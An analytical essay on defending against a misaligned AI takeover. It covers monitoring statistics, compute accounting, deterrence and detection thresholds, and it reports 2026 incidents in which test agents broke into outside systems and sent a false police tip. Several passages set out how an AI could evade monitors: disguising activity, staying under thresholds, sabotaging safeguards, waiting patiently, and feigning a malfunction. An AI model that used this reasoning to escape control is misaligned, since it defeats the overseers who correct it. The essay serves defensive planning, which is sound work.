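0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

so about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. This is only a rough guide to how many were real, since investigators can use a report without contacting the bank again, and many people they do ask about will be innocent.

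### Combining signals

A second, independent signal helps enormously. Suppose the government also has records of electricity use, and that a check on these is just as accurate as the first. If it investigates only the cases that both checks flag, it keeps 9.8 of the 10 real ones on average, while the false alerts fall to

9,999,990 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10

About half the alerts are now real. A third such check would leave almost no false ones.

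The two signals are unlikely to be independent in innocent cases. A fast-growing company buys chips, uses more electricity, hires people and moves more money, all for the same reason. If 5% of the innocent cases that trip the first check also trip the second, there are 500 false alerts instead of 10, and only about 2% of alerts are real. The most useful second signal is one that innocent growth doesn't produce, such as forged identity documents. Requiring two signals also means that an attacker can escape detection by avoiding only one of them.

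Anthropic carried out a search of this kind on its own records after its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in a few tests, to look for more cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

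If each incident took up one transcript, only one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts was a real case. A person spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work, so AI reviewers make previously hopeless searches possible. But a model that reviews closely related models may share their blind spots, or conceivably their goals, so here too one cause could defeat both safeguards.

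### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give enough dates to work out who noticed what.

| Date | Who | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
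| July 4–5 | OpenAI's security staff | An internal service had failed, and they opened a security incident |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | An automatic alert showed unusual activity, which led them to the agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face |

The agents sent their first unauthorized message on May 12, 68 days before the alert that exposed the full problem. Hugging Face was much quicker, publishing its notice on July 16, five days after the agents first ran their own commands on its servers. It had found the intrusion largely with its own AI but didn't know who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental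 attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day the notice came out, still unaware that its own models had carried it out.

A large volume of agent activity caused the July 4 failure by overloading the service. A resource monitor should detect this kind of unusual consumption, and people did notice it, then repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders handling the failure did not know the significance of the messages a colleague's team had seen in May. OpenAI had the observations it needed by early July, but nobody had put them together.

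Anthropic's cases took longer to discover. One of its four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. On July 18 another of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic may have noticed the tip before then.

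Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed several kinds of unintended behavior on October 9, describes their effects as minimal. People may well look less hard for harmless events than for harmful ones, so a more damaging action might have been found sooner. But these are only the incidents that somebody eventually found. Any that are still hidden have gone undetected for longer, and an AI that was carefully avoiding attention would presumably stay hidden longer too. Even 68 days is a long time if an AI is spreading, because copies that doubled every day would have filled every machine within reach long before then.

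### Attackers that need little, or already have enough

The agents in the OpenAI incident did most of their work on computers that the company had given them. Outsiders monitoring chip sales, electricity use and bank accounts would have seen nothing unusual, because an AI developer normally uses enormous amounts of computing, energy and money. This is probably the biggest gap in the defense, because a misaligned AI would most likely start out in a developer's own data center.

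Closing that gap requires checking what chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets inspectors verify parts of it, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. This method detects large uses better than small ones. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register covers 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 are far too few to train a frontier model, but they are enough to run 100 chips all month. Those chips could run 12 copies of a trillion-parameter AI, at eight chips per copy.

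Inspectors could also try to infer what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic, but whoever controls the software may be able to disguise one activity as another. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a finished model uses 20%. Training at half speed would then look more like running a finished model, but it would take twice as long.

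An AI running outside a developer's systems could get the resources it needs lawfully. It might earn money by selling software and spend it on rented servers. Many companies do the same, so banks would have no reason to report it. The AI could also work through people. An employee who orders equipment on an AI's advice leaves the same records as one who had the idea alone, and if the purchases are spread over a hundred such people, each one may look ordinary.

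How much computing, money and energy an AI needs depends on its task. An AI building power stations or robot factories could hardly avoid leaving large traces, and neither could a government secretly training a frontier model, so monitoring is a reasonable defense against both. It is much weaker against an AI that needs only a few servers and the trust of some well-placed people.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that their own mechanisms would hold against a superintelligence, which might make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch or break the cryptography that the checks rely on. If governments used AI to run the monitoring and that AI was misaligned, it could sabotage the system. They think it is probably futile to design mechanisms for that situation now, and that new ones would be necessary.

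### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

If an attack requires very few resources, the defender has to detect very small acquisitions. Bostrom took this reasoning to its conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. That turned out to be hard, but nobody knew it would be until physicists had worked it out.

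People can't undo an invention, and can't tell before making it whether it will be devastating. Bostrom concludes that if devastating inventions are possible, a civilization that keeps inventing will probably be devastated unless it changes how it is governed. One change he considers is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. He illustrates this with a world where everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officials look at anything suspicious. The capacity for such policing would have to exist beforehand, because a dangerous invention might spread faster than anyone could build that capacity.

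Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident the hypothesis is false. He also accepts that such a system could make lasting tyranny more likely, and warns that building it even for emergencies is risky, because someone else may decide when to use it.

Surveillance reduces liberty even if nobody misuses the recordings, because people who know that someone may be watching are less willing to read, say or join things that others might hold against them. Somebody usually does misuse the recordings. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency listed 12 cases from the previous decade in which staff had deliberately abused its surveillance powers, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. These abuses happened despite the agency's lawyers and auditors, and the list included only the cases that had come to light.

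The base rates are also worse. A system that watched 8 billion people and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would put 8 million innocent people under suspicion. A network of cameras and microphones on every person, with an AI to interpret them, would also be about the most useful thing a misaligned AI could capture. Bostrom's argument is therefore more persuasive when the threat is individuals with a dangerous recipe than when it is an opponent that might take over the monitoring.

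Monitoring large purchases of chips is much milder than this. A rule for sites with 10,000 chips or more would affect a limited number of companies and governments, and hardly anyone's private life. But as training gets cheaper and small sites begin to matter, there is pressure to lower the threshold. Scher and Thiergart warn that if people could pool ordinary gaming computers to train dangerous models, governments might have to choose between monitoring consumers' own machines and accepting that they would miss some training.

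## Whether the defenses survive an attacker that knows about them

Most of these defenses get weaker against an attacker that knows the defenders' published plans and chooses its moves to defeat them. An AI that has read a rule covering sites with 10,000 or more chips can build one with 9,999. It can buy generators if it expects a power cut, and if it expects people to hide, it can find out where before it attacks. Some writers argue that no such defense would help against a superintelligence.

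### The superior-attacker argument

In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The defenders' plans are public, or easy enough to guess.
2. A superintelligence can predict how those plans would turn out better than the people who wrote them.
3. It will therefore attack only when it expects the defenses to fail, or it will disable them first.
4. So the defenses won't help against it.

Much of the reasoning comes from Bostrom. In an interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he said a superintelligence that didn't want to be switched off would presumably foresee the attempt and take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous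 turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and may hide its plans, then strikes without warning once it is too strong for anyone to resist.

*Will there be warning shots?*, another page in the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. It says that once such an AI exists as an opponent, humanity has "essentially already lost". Soares told Good Morning America (2025) that fighting a superintelligence would be like a high school football team playing a professional one. Yudkowsky called planning for such a fight "a dumb plan". Both want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

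Writing about cutting off an AI's power, Colgan and colleagues say that if all the earlier ways of stopping it failed at once, this would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than bad luck.

It doesn't follow that the AI would succeed in arranging it. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, one of which is whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity. The four-step argument depends on the answer, and it moves too quickly from what the attacker knows to what it can do.

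### Knowing a defense and beating it

Cryptographers have long assumed that their opponents know how their systems work, or, as Shannon put it, that "the enemy knows the system". In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that it should cause no trouble if an enemy stole the system. In the modern version, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a cipher should depend only on the key, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

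An army can't keep a cipher machine secret for long if thousands of soldiers use it, but it can change the key every day. Petitcolas extends this to security in general. Any secret may leak, so a system should have few of them, and they should be easy to replace.

Several of the defenses meet this standard, because an attacker that knows how they work still needs the means to defeat them. AIvan can read everything ever published about one-time pads and still not learn what Alice wrote. The overspeed bolt on a steam turbine doesn't depend on a secret. Cutting the power also works fairly well. Although an AI surely knows that it runs on electricity, it has to get generators and fuel or copy itself elsewhere to survive the cut, which takes time and resources and might attract attention.

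Refuges do badly by the same standard. A hidden refuge depends on keeping its location secret, and if the location leaks, the people inside can't change it like a password and have to build another refuge.

Secrets may also be harder to keep from an AI than from a human enemy. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that routinely breaks into smartphones and other devices that can record people, so it always knows what they are planning, and only what they haven't yet decided stays secret. The essay compares this to chess where one player sees the whole board and the other sees only their own pieces and the enemy's pawns.

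### Committing to a random strategy

Game theorists can model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and chooses the best reply. Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea in 1934 to describe competing companies. Here the defenders commit by publishing their plan, and the attacker replies. The model assumes that the attacker replies perfectly, so within the game, a more intelligent attacker can't do any better.

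Suppose one team of inspectors can guard one of two sites each night. An attack on site A would cost $3 billion if nobody were guarding it, and an attack on site B would cost $1 billion. The team stops any attack on the site it guards. If it always guards A, the attacker goes to B and the defenders lose $1 billion. If it instead guards A with probability p, the expected losses, in billions, are

attack on A: 3 × (1 − p)

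attack on B: 1 × p

These are equal when p is 3/4, and both are then 0.75. The defenders can publish p and explain how they calculated it, and the attacker still can't expect to do more than $750 million of damage. Knowing the plan doesn't help the attacker, because the team rolls dice each night to decide where to go. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on games like this one to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

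Random checks also help with the attacker that builds just below a published threshold. Suppose inspectors visit a random 5% of all the smaller computing sites every month, and someone has split a forbidden training run among twenty of them. The chance that the inspectors visit at least one of the twenty in a given month is about

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

and over three months it is about 95%. This assumes that the inspectors would recognize the training run when they saw it. They would also have to choose the sites in a way the AI couldn't predict or alter. Physical dice might be safer than a computer for this.

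The calculation covers only the moves the defenders have thought of. If there is a third site that nobody has listed, the attacker can go there every night without meeting the team. An average is also less reassuring when a single loss would be permanent, because choosing at random can lower the chance of that loss but can't rule it out.

### Three stores among a hundred sites

Secrecy can protect a physical store as well as a message, but only up to a point. Suppose a government announces that it has hidden three emergency stores of medicine among 100 similar warehouses, without saying which ones. An attacker that can destroy k warehouses, and has to choose them at random, gets all three stores with probability

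k(k − 1)(k − 2) / (100 × 99 × 98)

This is 12% if the attacker can destroy 50 warehouses, 51% if it can destroy 80, and 73% if it can destroy 90. Keeping the secret helps a lot against an attacker that can destroy half the sites, but not much against one that can destroy nearly all of them.

The table shows how these chances change if some of the secret leaks or the government adds more warehouses.

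| Situation | Chance of losing every store if the attacker destroys 50 sites | If it destroys 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Three stores among 100 sites | 12% | 73% |
| The same, but the attacker knows where one store is | 24% | 81% |
| The same, but it knows where two are | 49% | 90% |
| Six stores among 100 sites | 1.3% | 52% |
| Three stores among 200 sites | 1.5% | 9% |

Against the stronger attacker, adding 100 empty warehouses works far better than doubling the number of stores. The empty warehouses need guards and deliveries to look real, or the attacker can ignore them. If the attacker obtained a delivery schedule that listed all three stores, the chance of losing them would rise to 100%.

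Empty warehouses help only because this attacker can destroy a fixed number of sites. An attack that spreads by itself, such as malware, may instead reach a fixed share of them, so hiding is a weaker defense against malware than against missiles. If malware gets into 90% of sites, the chance of losing all three stores is about 0.9³, or 73%, whether there are 100 sites or 10,000.

### Chess with missing pieces

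The comparison with Stockfish supports the claim that a superior planner wins, at least when both sides start equal. Chess players can test unequal starts by playing at odds, where the stronger side begins without one or more of its pieces.

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), a blogger who writes as titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and 2850 for the best human player. By the usual formula, they had one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an even game. They won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without its bishops, and about one in fifty when it started without a rook.

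When the engine played without its queen, titotal tried to avoid bad blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the traditional count, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and the engine had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

This looked like good evidence that a modest head start is enough, until people built engines specially for playing at odds. According to a comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an ordinary engine picks its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it gives up most of its attacking chances when it is behind. The newer engines, versions of one called Leela, model their opponents as strong humans who sometimes make mistakes, and look for positions where a mistake is likely.

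The results in the table come from Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and three posts by the project that develops the engine: *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the odds engines on his home computers.

| Opponent | What Leela played without | Time for each player | Leela's result |
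|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | The queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drew the match |
| Awonder Liang, a grandmaster | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 6 wins, 4 draws, no losses |
| Liang | A knight | Longer games | No wins, 3 draws, 1 loss |
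| 17 players with ratings from 1900 to 2463 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | The queen, while Xiong gave up a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to beat the engine overall at that handicap and speed. Two other grandmasters and nine international masters, the rank just below, each scored less than half the points.

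A large enough head start does beat superior skill. Xiong won, and so did five of the players in Jerusalem. But the head start has to be much larger than the games against Stockfish suggested. titotal, a casual player, had found it easy to beat Stockfish when it played without its queen. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a player now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen, because people have since built an engine that is better at playing without one. Anyone who uses experience with today's AI to estimate how much of a lead humanity needs could underestimate it in the same way.

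The lead is also easy to waste. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost despite scoring over 90%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error made the game close. A government that starts with every power station and army in the world could lose its lead the same way, by making many small mistakes.

More time helps the weaker player a great deal. Liang lost six of his ten fast games and none of the four slower ones. Leela Chess Zero puts the gap between blitz and slow chess at about 600 rating points when Leela plays without a rook. If this carries over to other contests, measures that only slow an attack could be worth more than they seem, because they would give people time to notice traps they would otherwise miss.

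### Whether the world is a no-win position

In his newsletter essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues more generally that some positions have no winning move, so intelligence can't find one.

Hoel argues that intelligence often matters less as games get more complicated, because small errors in prediction grow and numbers and resources count for more. His example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies. He guesses that great human players would probably beat a superintelligence consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent takes on all of humanity. That is like starting StarCraft with a single drone on a map the opponent's bases already cover.

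The usual reply is that the real world allows more moves than chess. titotal, who broadly agrees with Hoel, lists several things that chess lacks, including secret information, a much greater range of strategies, new technology, and betrayal, and thinks that all of these favor the more intelligent side.

Hoel's readers add two more objections. One is that someone can steer a complicated system with small nudges without being able to predict it. The other is that people may hand over control because the AI makes better decisions than they do, and then they would be the ones without a winning move.

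The second objection seems more serious, because it challenges Hoel's description of the starting position. An AI that runs in a developer's own data centers, writes much of its code and advises its managers has far more than one drone. Hoel's argument works best for an AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and repairs.

The way chess engines win also gives Hoel's side some support. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that engines rediscovered many of the openings that people already played. They control the center and attack weaknesses as people do, and they overtook people by doing this more consistently, not by finding secret shortcuts. If a superintelligence fought like that, blocking the familiar methods would block much of what it could do. But chess has fixed rules, so we can't infer from it how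 often a better player would find an entirely new weapon.

An even bigger difference is that a chess player has to move when their turn comes, while an AI without the resources to win can choose not to attack.

### Disabling the defenses first

Instead of waiting for the defenses to become inadequate, the AI could try to sabotage them in advance. That is an attack too, though, and somebody might notice it. Suppose it has to disable 30 safeguards, such as manual switches and emergency radios, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of discovery. The chance that people discover at least one is

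1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If an AI must sabotage 30 safeguards separately and has a 95% chance of going undetected each time, it has only about a 21% chance of going undetected every time. But if one company maintains all 30, a single act of sabotage might disable them all, with only a 5% chance of detection. This is another reason to buy from several suppliers.

Discovery is useful only if people understand what they have found. A radio usually breaks because of an ordinary fault, so inspectors would need to compare failures across organizations to recognize an attack. OpenAI failed to make such comparisons among the warnings it had within a single company.

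### Deterrence, and what it does to a patient attacker

A defense can affect an attacker's decision even if it isn't certain to work. Gruetzemacher argues that a rogue AI faces more uncertainty in planning a takeover when societies are resilient and can credibly contain it, and that this may deter it.

A simple model gives an idea of when it would. Say that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to behave is worth w. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the AI should attack only when

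p > w

An AI that gets much of what it wants by behaving might have a w of 0.6. Defenses that lower p, its chance of success, from 0.8 to 0.5 would deter it. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might have a w of 0.05, and it would attack even if defenses had cut p to 0.1. Gruetzemacher also expects that systems may take significant risks if they know they will soon be replaced.

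Some AIs may be impossible to deter. Bostrom describes one that doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects the developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose, in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next version more.

The main objection to deterrence is that it rewards patience. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a year. Let r be the chance that people discover or replace it in the meantime. Waiting is the better choice if

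(1 − r) × 0.9 > 0.5

which means that r has to be below about 44%. Stronger defenses make waiting more attractive if the AI expects to overcome them later, and publishing them tells it roughly how strong it has to become.

Defenders can respond by raising r, for example with better monitoring or by replacing models more often. But if they raise it above 44%, this AI's best option is to attack now, with an even chance of winning. It would be much safer to first reduce the AI's immediate chance of success, to 5%, say, and only then raise r. Defenders may not be able to choose that order, because developers replace models on a commercial schedule.

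Deterrence that only delays an attack still has some value, because developers may find the misalignment, or learn how to build a safer system, before the AI attacks. But they may not use the time well, and if the attacker is improving faster than the defenders, the delay helps the attacker more.

A threat deters only if the AI expects people to carry it out. Suppose letting an attack continue would do a country 8 units of harm, and a wide shutdown would do 10. Once the attack has begun, the government would rather let it continue than shut down, and an AI that can work this out ignores the threat. If the government had bound itself beforehand to an automatic shutdown, and the AI stood to lose from one, the AI would have a reason not to attack, and the country might suffer neither harm. Storing enough food and fuel to reduce the harm of a shutdown from 10 to 6 would also make the threat believable,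 without binding anyone.

An automatic shutdown could be disastrous if it went off by mistake or an attacker deliberately triggered it. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns because of the risk of false positives. He might make an exception if the AI has left people unable to order a shutdown themselves, and suggests an extremely high threshold for such triggers. Whether or not the trigger is automatic, the government would have to announce the arrangement to discourage attacks, though a secret trigger might still stop one.

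### Attackers that don't wait

The argument about patience applies only to an AI that is good at judging its own chances. Many AIs that might cause trouble would be less capable than that. The AIs in the 2026 incidents acted long before they could have overcome a serious response, and people eventually found out what they had done. Defenses that a superintelligence could beat may still stop an AI like these, or a criminal using one.

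Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an early disaster would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent AI, but they doubt that people would learn the right lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a pathogen, for example, companies might respond that the world needed an even more capable AI to defend it. They point out that governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though experts were still debating whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

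That is a reasonable warning about politics, but stopping a moderately capable AI saves lives whatever people conclude from it afterwards. The warning is an objection to having the defenses only if success against weak attackers makes governments overconfident about strong ones, which could well happen. Titotal's nine wins out of ten, for example, were poor evidence for expecting a win against Leela.

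### What disclosure does to each defense

The defenses differ widely in how much an attacker gains from reading about them.

| Defense | What the attacker gains from the published plan | What defenders should keep secret or leave to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and mechanical safety devices | Very little | The keys |
| Switching off data centers | A reason to get generators or spread copies first | Backup ways of sending the order |
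| Cutting networks | Knowledge of which links it needs to replace | Which links will go first |
| Duplicate systems | The name of a supplier or design that all the copies share | Where the disconnected copies are |
| Manual controls and emergency supplies | Little, unless it can sabotage them beforehand | The locations of some of the supplies |
| Refuges | Nearly everything, if the plan gives their locations | Their locations, which are hard to change |
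| Monitoring | The thresholds to stay under | Which smaller sites and purchases inspectors will check |
| A threat to shut everything down | A reason not to attack, if it believes the threat | Nothing about the threat itself |

A government could publish the general plan for most of these defenses and keep a few details secret, much as Kerckhoffs advised. The AI would probably guess the general plan anyway, since measures like cutting the power are obvious.

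Disclosure also helps the defenders. Outside experts can find mistakes in a published plan, and the many hospitals, utilities and internet companies that would have to carry it out can practice it. A secret plan might surprise the attacker but still fail because these organizations were unprepared.

### Keeping safety plans out of training data

Some people have proposed hiding the plans from AI in particular, by removing them from the text it learns from. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that to deceive competent overseers, a misaligned AI has to understand that it is in training, what behavior people want to see, and how they test for deception. The essay argues that an AI could hardly work all this out from scratch, so it calls removing the relevant documents "low hanging fruit".

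The essay suggests leaving machine learning research papers and the main online AI alignment forums out of the training data, which it guesses would remove about 80% of the dangerous material. An AI meant to help with safety research could study the material later, once developers were convinced it was safe, though they would still hide the exact tests from it.

One objection is that an AI capable of taking over the world could think of the same ideas itself, or look them up if it had internet access. The essay concedes that a superintelligence might infer what had been filtered out, but answers that nobody knows this for sure and that filtering takes little effort.

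Filtering probably helps most with details that nobody could infer, such as which three warehouses hold the medicine or which questions will be on next month's test. Defenders shouldn't publish those details anyway. Filtering out general ideas that anyone might think of may delay a moderately capable AI but is unlikely to stop a superintelligence.

Another reason to filter training data is that stories about dangerous AI might lead models trained on them to behave dangerously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or building a successor loyal to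 the model.

| What the model had read about AI | How often it chose the misaligned action | On topics that the added documents did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus invented documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

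Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, though the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Some of the benefit lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The invented documents about misaligned AI did no lasting harm in this test, since the model trained on them did slightly better than the ordinary one after the later training.

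Tice and colleagues measured which of two written options small models choose. They didn't test whether an AI is easier to stop if it has never read about a defense, which is what matters for secrecy. Their results do weaken the argument for withholding safety plans because reading them corrupts a model, since developers can apparently get a larger benefit by adding text to the training data and leaving the plans in. Leaving them in would also let AI help people find flaws in the plans, provided the AI checking them isn't the one they are meant to stop.

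## How sure one must be before acting

A government that receives a warning of an AI attack may have to decide whether to cut off computers or power before it knows if the warning is true. Whether acting is worthwhile depends on how probable a real attack is and on three other quantities:

- C is the cost of the measure, which people pay whether or not the alarm is true.
- L is the loss that a real attack would cause if nobody took the measure.
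- e is the measure's effectiveness, the fraction of L that it would avert.

If the probability of a real attack is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C for certain, plus the part of the loss that the measure fails to avert, which averages p(1 − e)L. Acting is therefore better when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a real attack above which a measure is worth its cost.

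Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version that assumes preparing for a storm prevents all the damage, so e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting model, gives 1% to 20% as typical thresholds for severe weather. Doctors have had a similar rule since 1975. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. Similarly, pausing one AI model should require less certainty than cutting off the world's electricity.

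### Three illustrations

In the table, L is 8 billion lives, or roughly everyone alive. The costs and effectiveness are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost in lives (C) | Effectiveness (e) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional computing shutdown | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| Worldwide power shutdown | 500 million | 0.25 | 25% |
| The same, but less effective | 500 million | 0.05 | 125% |

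The estimate of 500 million deaths is for a shutdown long enough for food and medicine to run out. Scaling up the death toll from Spain's one-day blackout to the whole world gave only about 28,000 deaths.

In the last case, even certainty wouldn't justify the shutdown, because it would kill 500 million people to save 400 million.

Doubling the effectiveness e therefore strengthens the case for acting exactly as much as doubling the probability p does, though arguments about AI risk are mostly about p. If officials thought that 0.25 and 0.05 were equally likely values of e, they should use the average, 0.15, which gives a threshold for p of about 42%. If Vermeer's electromagnetic pulse hurt people's defenses more than it hurt the AI, e would be negative, and no probability would be high enough to justify acting.

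### Small error rates add up

Suppose a system checks for an attack once a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%, and over ten years it is 31%. To keep the ten-year figure below 1%, the daily chance would have to be under about 1 in 360,000. If twenty countries each ran a system like the original one independently, a false alarm somewhere within ten years would be almost certain.

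This is especially dangerous if the alarm automatically starts a shutdown. The more effective power shutdown in the table would kill 500 million people, so a 31% chance of one false alarm over the decade means about 150 million deaths on average. In a real attack, the same shutdown would save 2 billion people, a net gain of 1.5 billion after subtracting the people it kills. Even if the system never missed an attack, it would be worth having only if the chance of an attack in those ten years was above about 10%.

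### Gathering evidence while the AI spreads

Officials can wait for more evidence after the first warning. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing, a way to stop collecting evidence as soon as there is enough. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

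Suppose investigators examine one network a day, and the result is suspicious 80% of the time if an attack is under way and 20% of the time if not. Each suspicious result then multiplies the odds of an attack by four, and each clean one divides them by four. If the chance of an attack starts at 1 in 100,000, it rises to about 0.016% once suspicious results outnumber clean ones by two, which is enough for the regional computing shutdown. The chance passes the 25% threshold for the worldwide power shutdown once suspicious results outnumber clean ones by eight. In a real attack, investigators would need about three days on average to reach the regional threshold and about thirteen to reach the worldwide one.

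Permanent monitoring needs a small change, because after a quiet year the clean results would far outnumber any new suspicious ones. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed solving this by keeping a running total that never falls below zero. The table applies this to the same daily checks and assumes that the AI's copies double every day.

| Lead needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a real attack | Growth in copies by then |
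|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 days | 2.8 days | 7-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 6.1 days | 70-fold |
| 6 | 25 years | 9.4 days | 700-fold |
| 8 | 400 years | 12.8 days | 7,000-fold |

Raising the required lead by two makes false alarms at least sixteen times rarer and delays the decision by a little over three days. That would be well worth the delay if the measure stayed equally effective, but a shutdown becomes less effective as the AI spreads. Suppose the effectiveness of the power shutdown starts at 0.25 and halves every two days. The confidence needed to justify it rises from 25% to 50% after two days and 100% after four. Investigators who need thirteen days to become 25% sure could never justify it.

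Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how much of the measure's force would survive the wait. Say officials think there is a 40% chance of a real attack, and one more day of investigation would settle the question. Ordering the power shutdown now saves, on average,

0.4 × 2 billion − 500 million = 300 million lives

Waiting, and acting only if the attack is real, saves 600 million if e is still 0.25. If e has dropped to 0.15 by then, waiting saves only

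0.4 × (1.2 billion − 500 million) = 280 million lives

and officials should act at once.

The faster a takeover, the sooner officials must act once the probability passes the threshold. But urgency does not justify acting below the threshold, where a measure would be expected to do more harm than it prevents. If an AI could win within hours, officials could rely only on measures that do little enough harm to be taken on the first suspicion, and perhaps none of those would work. Colgan and colleagues point out that even in a slower takeover, officials may fail to agree in time that control has been lost.

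### Attackers that manipulate the alarm

An AI that knows the threshold can try to stay below it. If it makes its activity look completely innocent, checks give suspicious results equally often with and without an attack, so running more of them doesn't help. If a partial disguise lowers the share of suspicious checks during an attack to 30%, compared with 20% when there is no attack, investigators need more than a year on average to gather the evidence that would take thirteen days without the disguise, even if they know the new rate. But keeping up the disguise may force the AI to act more slowly, which gives defenders more time.

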